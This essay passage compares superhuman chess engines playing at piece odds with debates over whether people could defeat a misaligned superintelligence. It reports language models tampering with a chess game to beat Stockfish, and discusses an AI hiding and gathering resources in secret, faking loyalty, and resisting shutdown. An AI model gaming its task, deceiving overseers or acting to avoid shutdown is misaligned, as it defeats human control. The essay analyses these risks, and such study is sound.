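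Fast games went much worse for people. In May 2025, Nakamura played 16 games at knight odds, with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. He won the first, drew two and lost 13. Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on home computers, pointed out that this was a comparatively good result, since players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version without winning any. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura later lost 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, although he had expected the larger handicap to help more.

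A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test. The human players had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, and they earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, up to twelve games at once on one home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

Leela therefore scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. You can run the Elo formula backwards to turn such a score into a rating gap. Where s is the share of the points that a player scores, the gap is

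$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{s}{1-s} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{22}{9} \approx 155$$

Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2166. Adding 155 gives 2321, so Leela without a rook did about as well as a person rated 2321 would have with all the pieces. With only 31 games, luck could easily have shifted this figure by a hundred points either way.

The five human wins required very accurate play. Lichess bases a player's accuracy score on an engine's evaluation of their moves. The human scored at least 97% in every win, while some people lost with scores above 90%. The losers seldom made obvious blunders. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something, then won as they made further small errors.

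Leela's team used these games to estimate that a person needs a rating of about 2400 (international master level) for an even match in classical chess at rook odds, and about 2600 (strong grandmaster level) at knight odds. The rook figure is higher than 2321 partly because many of the players were teenagers or younger, and probably better than their ratings. Leela also did better against the titled players, performing at 2417. There is much less evidence for the knight figure, because only two knight-odds games were played in Jerusalem. Leela won both, one of them against the highest-rated player there. If 2600 is right, Magnus Carlsen, at about 2850, would score roughly 80% in a slow match at knight odds.

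Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match at queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela starts without its queen and the person starts without one knight. With three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% against the international masters and a grandmaster who tried on the first day. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. After several days Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20 to 14, although he lost more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up scored 25–32, and nobody else came close. Kaufman then offered the same prize for blitz games in which Leela starts without its two knights, and expected that winning it would again take someone of about Xiong's strength.

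### Why the figures are hard to compare

Thinking time makes a very large difference. In blitz games at rook odds against members of the world's top 50, Leela performed at 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. When Kaufman announced the queen-for-knight prize on a chess programmers' forum, the programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing, since people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, answered that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that secret engine use is harder to catch in slow games. But Kaufman agreed that any rating from such a match should be lowered by several hundred points for long time limits.

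Online results also make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs games downloaded from Lichess, suggests two reasons. Once people start to win regularly, they stop playing or give themselves a harder task, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace. A commenter adds that people may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. Jerusalem avoided most of these problems with a fixed schedule and prizes.

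A handicap's value in rating points also depends on who receives it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman puts an extra knight at about 1,000 points for an international master. When Kaufman was rated about 2400 and gave students knight odds, he was evenly matched with a student rated 1800, so the knight was worth 600 points. A knight makes up for the 200-point gap between players rated 1100 and 900, and for an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50 points. Weak players soon lose a piece anyway, so starting with an extra one helps them less. This is how titotal's father could win without a queen when titotal was a child.

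### Resources against intelligence

titotal was right that a large enough advantage beats a better player. One of the commenters on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 games of chess in their life, and still beat Leela after a handful of losses when it started without both bishops and both knights. Miles's claim, taken as a claim about any starting position, is false.

But the advantage has to be much larger than titotal's experiment suggested. In that experiment, a player rated 1100 seemed fairly safe with an extra queen. Leela's team wrote that by December 2025 a person needed to be almost an international master just to break even at queen odds in blitz. The faster time limit explains some of the difference, but even allowing 600 rating points for it leaves several hundred, because developers had since built an engine for playing at odds. The results surprised even them.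 Kaufman (2025), in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, recalls that they first expected one version to be competitive at knight odds with players rated around 2400 on Lichess. By July 2025 it was crushing such players while giving them two knights.

This seems to me the most useful result for thinking about AI. If you judge how large an advantage people need by watching a system that isn't trying to exploit them, you will underestimate it, and you can't tell from the chess results by how much. Chess experts got this wrong even though they had studied the game all their lives.

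The same games also suggest how the side with more resources should play. However strong Leela is, it can win from a lost position only if its human opponent makes mistakes. People make fewer mistakes when they have time to think and when they simplify the position. With Stockfish's help they would make almost none, which is why Kaufman worried so much about cheating. This fits titotal's suggestion that a weaker AI on our side might be enough, provided we control it and it is good at spotting the other side's tricks.

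However, Kaufman's figures for the value of a knight show that extra material is worth little to players who don't know how to use it. titotal made the same point, but mainly to explain why an adult with a head start can beat Stockfish where a child would lose to a parent. If people are closer to the child in a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity's head start in armies and factories might help much less than a simple count suggests.

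Another reply is that the AI would not start the game while it was a queen down. In titotal's scenario, people discover a rogue AI early and turn their armies on it. A reader of titotal's blog objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deceit is also a contest of intelligence. A commenter on LessWrong argued that a side that is smarter but has fewer resources should cooperate, make allies, hide and gather resources in secret. The commenter concluded that a story in which the AI goes to war at once has it choosing a worse strategy than a person in its place would. Leela, by contrast, can't put off the game until it has its queen back.

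I think this reply holds for an AI that can choose when the conflict starts, but it doesn't show that every AI could choose. An AI might be capable enough to want to hide but not capable enough to succeed, especially if people were looking for it, and while it waited it could be found out or replaced. titotal's argument covers the case where people find the AI in time. It gives them a reason to look early, while their advantage is greatest, but doesn't assure them that they will find anything.

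Some readers on LessWrong thought the experiment was pointless because we can learn almost nothing from the handicap an amateur needs against Stockfish about what people would need against an AI in the real world. One reader defended it, arguing that if Stockfish had kept winning however many pieces it gave up, that would have been a reason to worry more. titotal had already conceded most of the objection. A queen is 30% more material, but that doesn't mean 30% more people would be enough against an AI, since human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. But titotal also thought people's real advantage could be far greater than a queen if the AI still depended on them for its electricity and servers when the world's militaries came after it.

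## Where does the world differ from a chessboard?

Handicap games change the starting position but keep the rules of chess, and many critics think the comparison fails because of those rules. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine in 2018, in an article that Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes. Chess players see the whole board, so a program only has to search ahead from the current position. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, added that most real-world strategic dealings involve hidden information. A company negotiating a contract, for example, doesn't know the lowest price the other side would accept.

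Hidden information, which chess lacks, has protected people against programs less than one might expect. In the board game Stratego, you can't see the ranks of your opponent's pieces until they fight yours. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws. One of its neural networks estimates what the hidden pieces are, and the program then searches the positions that fit the estimate.

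The stronger part of the objection is about practice. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, which was possible only because a computer can simulate Stratego exactly. Nobody can simulate a war or an election that well. Even simple physical tasks are hard to simulate. The *Quanta* article describes robot arms that learned basic physics in simulation but still needed real-world experience to screw on a bottle cap, because the simulation missed details of how surfaces touch.

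The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, explain why this makes training hard. Suppose a system gets its reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance that an attempt reaches the reward is

$$(1-p)^H$$

If each step of a plan independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 4 in 100,000 get through 1,000. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, while a politician who loses an election can't replay the campaign.

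### Winning outside the rules

Defenders of the comparison reply that an open world favours the smarter side. A superintelligence would have no edge at tic-tac-toe, but chess gives a strong player more room to use their skill, and Go gives more still. A comment on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests extending that series to richer domains, where a superintelligence's advantage would be larger than in chess.

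In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research showed that language models sometimes go outside the rules of chess to win. It gave models access to a computer on which they could play against Stockfish, and told them to win. They had no realistic chance of winning by ordinary play. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason at length before they answer, tried only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play wouldn't work.

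The instructions asked for a win and didn't forbid tampering, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models would knowingly defy their users. It is better evidence that being much stronger at chess, as Stockfish was, doesn't protect a player against an opponent that acts outside the rules. But people can act outside the rules too, for instance by switching the computer off. When actions aren't limited to legal moves, the advantage goes to whichever side finds the useful options first and has the means to carry them out, which may or may not be the more intelligent one.

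### How far ahead anyone can see

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* mainly argues that AlphaZero, though far stronger than any person, isn't all that strange. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. DeepMind found many human concepts in its network, such as the balance of material, along with many quantities that nobody could interpret. Experts can usually list the pros and cons that make one of its moves a candidate, even if they can't say why that move is better than the alternatives. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Grandmasters learned from it to push the pawns on the edge of the board a bit more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns, but the quality of play in world championship matches didn't suddenly jump.

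According to the post, we should expect something similar from a superintelligence. If asked to improve a paperclip factory, it would recommend good equipment, cheap metal and economies of scale, much as a management consultant would. If asked for a fusion power plant, it would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and then need experiments. It would also need a source of energy for anything it wanted to do.

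The post estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play at a rating of about 1500, but Leela has since performed several hundred points better at queen odds, at least in blitz. The rest of the post is a fair answer to anyone who thinks of superintelligence as magic, and its point about energy matters in practice, because power stations take years to build and are hard to hide. But understanding a move doesn't help you much if you can't find a reply to it. AlphaZero beats people mostly by applying ideas they already know more consistently than they do. Go is a less comforting example, as a comment under the post points out. After AlphaGo, professionals took up early corner invasions that teachers had discouraged for generations.

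In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that living things, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict fully. Progress then depends on experiments, which are slow whoever designs them. Lee thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's own reasoning supports this. They compare training an AI to evolution, whose results nobody, however clever, could have predicted in detail. Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

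Designing something can be easier than predicting it, which offers a way out of the contradiction. A gardener who can't forecast next month's weather can still build a greenhouse. But the gardener has learned from many earlier greenhouses, so Lee's point about experiments still stands, and a week does look like a wild guess.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how much headroom a given task has, meaning how much room there is to outdo people at it. Forks have little headroom, since existing forks already do nearly everything a fork can do. Weather forecasting may also have little, because the weather is chaotic. In a contest, however, being slightly better than your opponent helps even if neither of you can predict far ahead. Chess engines stop searching long before the end of most games, and they win because people foresee even less. So a limit on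 foresight protects the weaker side only if it also shrinks the gap between the two sides.

### People with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI far better than people in many fields. But they argue that people will have AI tools to help them, unlike in a chess match, and that these tools will narrow the gap.

Barak and Edelman then divide AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. A goal is short-term if you can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. Maximising a country's GDP over a generation and taking over the world are long-term goals. They think people would lose control only if someone built powerful AIs with long-term goals and, in several key domains, those AIs were much more powerful than any AI with short-term goals. Without that advantage,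 people could use short-term AI to compete with them.

They doubt this mainly because the world is chaotic. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but further ahead the advantage disappears. Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to lose its advantage in the same way when it comes to running a company or a country. An AI engineer would be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive might be hardly better at all. As evidence they cite test scores from the Swedish army:

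| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mostly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

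They also expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, and see no reason why such training should reliably produce long-term goals. Suppose an AI programmer earns a reward whenever its code passes a test. If training rewards each task separately, the AI never gains by sacrificing one task for the next, so training wouldn't teach it to write a faulty test, accept one failure and then collect easy rewards on later tasks. They think people could also extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, and check plans that people would never have found themselves.

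The Swedish figures are weak support. They show who gets a job, which also depends on ambition and connections, and are little guide to how much intelligence helps once you have it. Among company heads, average intelligence rises with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. The weather example also leaves out the gains from repeated short-term forecasts. A farmer with better five-day forecasts can't tell what next summer will be like, but will bring in the hay at the right moment more often than the neighbours, year after year. An AI could get far ahead in this way without a brilliant long-range plan. Barak and Edelman could answer that people's own AI tools would supply the same forecasts, in which case the outcome depends on how good those tools are.

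One commenter on the essay argued that an AI needs only one long-range scheme to work, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such scheme fails. Another objected to calling science short-term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

Grace raises the same possibility about people with tools, but lists advantages an independent AI agent might still have over them. Some abilities may not be available as tools. An agent can also fit every part of its work to the final goal, and it can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic uses it more often than someone who needs a calculator. Grace thinks this last advantage matters little for large, important decisions, where using a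 tool is worth the trouble. It matters more when events move quickly, so people with tools would probably be at their weakest in a fast conflict.

In advanced chess, which Kasparov introduced, each player consults an engine but makes the final choice. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Still, an amateur who copies Stockfish's moves will beat Magnus Carlsen. Lee considers this a glaring flaw in the chess analogy, because someone facing an engine can run their own copy of it and have about an even chance. For him, the question is whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best.

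Stockfish gives everyone the same advice, however, whereas a copy of a rogue AI might share the rogue's goals. Lee expects that developers will still be able to retrain copies to help us. That is plausible for the systems he describes, whose behaviour people can change fairly easily, but it assumes that someone can tell a loyal adviser from one pretending to be loyal. An even chance of winning is also much less attractive when a single loss would be disastrous.

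### Tasks that last for days

When GPT-3 was the leading example of a language model, Barak and Edelman noted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had had very limited success outside games. That is no longer true. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with large gains in coding and mathematics.

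METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so the trend would take

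$$3.6 \times \log_2 \frac{2000}{27} \approx 22 \text{ months}$$

to get there, which means the autumn of 2028.

Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would do best where people can grade the work, and some of METR's results fit this prediction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long tasks don't require long-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense. A model that spends 27 hours writing a program to meet a specification still has a short-term goal.

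The trend does give less reason to hope that people will stick to short-horizon systems. If customers want agents that can work unattended for months, a company that refuses to build them will lose business. Barak and Edelman themselves said that people could lose control if those who restricted themselves to short-term AI fell far behind.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend exaggerates what AI can do in real work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam finds that the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. This gap makes 2028 look early. But OpenAI's agents are improving at real work too, completing an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

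METR's trend also gives a rough idea of how far Lee's second-best AI would trail the best one. A laboratory four months behind the leader would have models with less than half the leader's time horizon, though nobody knows how much that would matter in a conflict.

### Would it be an opponent?

Chess players are opponents by definition, but the two sides disagree about whether an AI would oppose people at all. Grace gives several reasons why it might not. Its goals might be short-term, like those of someone who cares only about winning their current timed game and so shouldn't spend that time gathering money to invest in better chess. An AI could also try to make Walmart profitable without seizing every possible means of doing so, as most employees do. And taking over the world is such an inefficient way to pursue most goals that it may never be worth considering.

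An AI's values might also be close enough to ours. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but programs that generate faces rarely leave out the nose. If AI learns our values as well as it learns faces, the result might be fine.

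A system can learn what people value without valuing it, which weakens this comparison. Grace acknowledges this, and says that an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to share our values could have almost any goal. MIRI thinks a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the example of the peacock, whose tail makes it easier for predators to catch. Selection for survival and reproduction produced a taste for long tails that nobody would have predicted, and they expect training to produce equally unexpected goals.

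Such an AI could become an opponent without hating anyone. Grace gives the example of two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are in conflict. This kind of competition for resources is the best reason to expect something like a chess match. But the argument also requires an assumption that the chess analogy doesn't support, which is that the AI wants a great deal and wants it badly enough to take it from us.

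Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people won't be able to design AIs that reliably share human values. But he thinks they are wrong about power, because a rogue AI would start with far less of it than governments and large companies have. He points to the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park. They helped win a war, but none of them gained much political power, because their work depended on resources that governments controlled.

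That example would be more convincing if the scientists had tried to take over, but most of them wanted their governments to win. In Grace's better version of the argument, power comes mostly from what a society has accumulated and from a person's place in it. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. People might refuse an AI a place in society by denying it property, wages and legal rights. But Grace also expects AI to be better than people at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating. MIRI adds that, unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, an AI can be given ten times the computing power, perhaps just by connecting ten times as many chips. Grace concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

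### After the defeat

Losing to machines has done chess players little harm. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?*, Judit Polgar, the strongest woman ever to play chess, and Ernő Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, write about the joy of mastering chess or solving the cube even though machines do both better (Polgar and Rubik, 2026). Almost anyone who plays online could consult an engine stronger than the world champion, but chess sites forbid it and work hard to catch cheats, so people can go on competing with each other. They can keep engines out because engines don't try to enter games on their own.

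Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, jokes that he was the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, though he remained world champion until 2000 and IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat him. He now wants democratic countries to have a positive vision of AI, with better cancer treatment and safer cars, and warns that authoritarian governments will keep developing it even if free societies stop. He accepts that the risks are serious but thinks predictions that AI will soon end the world are theatrical and light on specifics. In an interview excerpted by Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, he says that "Humans still have a monopoly on evil" and that the danger comes from bad actors, who can use AI to do more harm.

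Deep Blue beat Kasparov without malice, though, and the warning about superintelligence doesn't assume malice either. Kasparov's complaint that the warning lacks specifics is harder to assess. If Vingean uncertainty is real, nobody can list the moves a superintelligence would make, so the lack of detail is expected. But that lack also makes the warning hard to check, so Kasparov is entitled to ask for other evidence.

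In ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, a strong chess player who leads Google's AI research, shares Kasparov's concern that bad actors, from individuals to nation states, could turn technology meant for curing diseases to harmful ends. But he worries more than Kasparov about AI going rogue, even though his company built AlphaZero and he has seen that a superhuman chess program can be harmless.

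AlphaZero was harmless partly because it had no aims beyond the board. Deep Blue didn't resist when IBM retired it, because its calculations didn't extend past the end of the game. An AI with goals in the world would usually be less likely to achieve them if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that.
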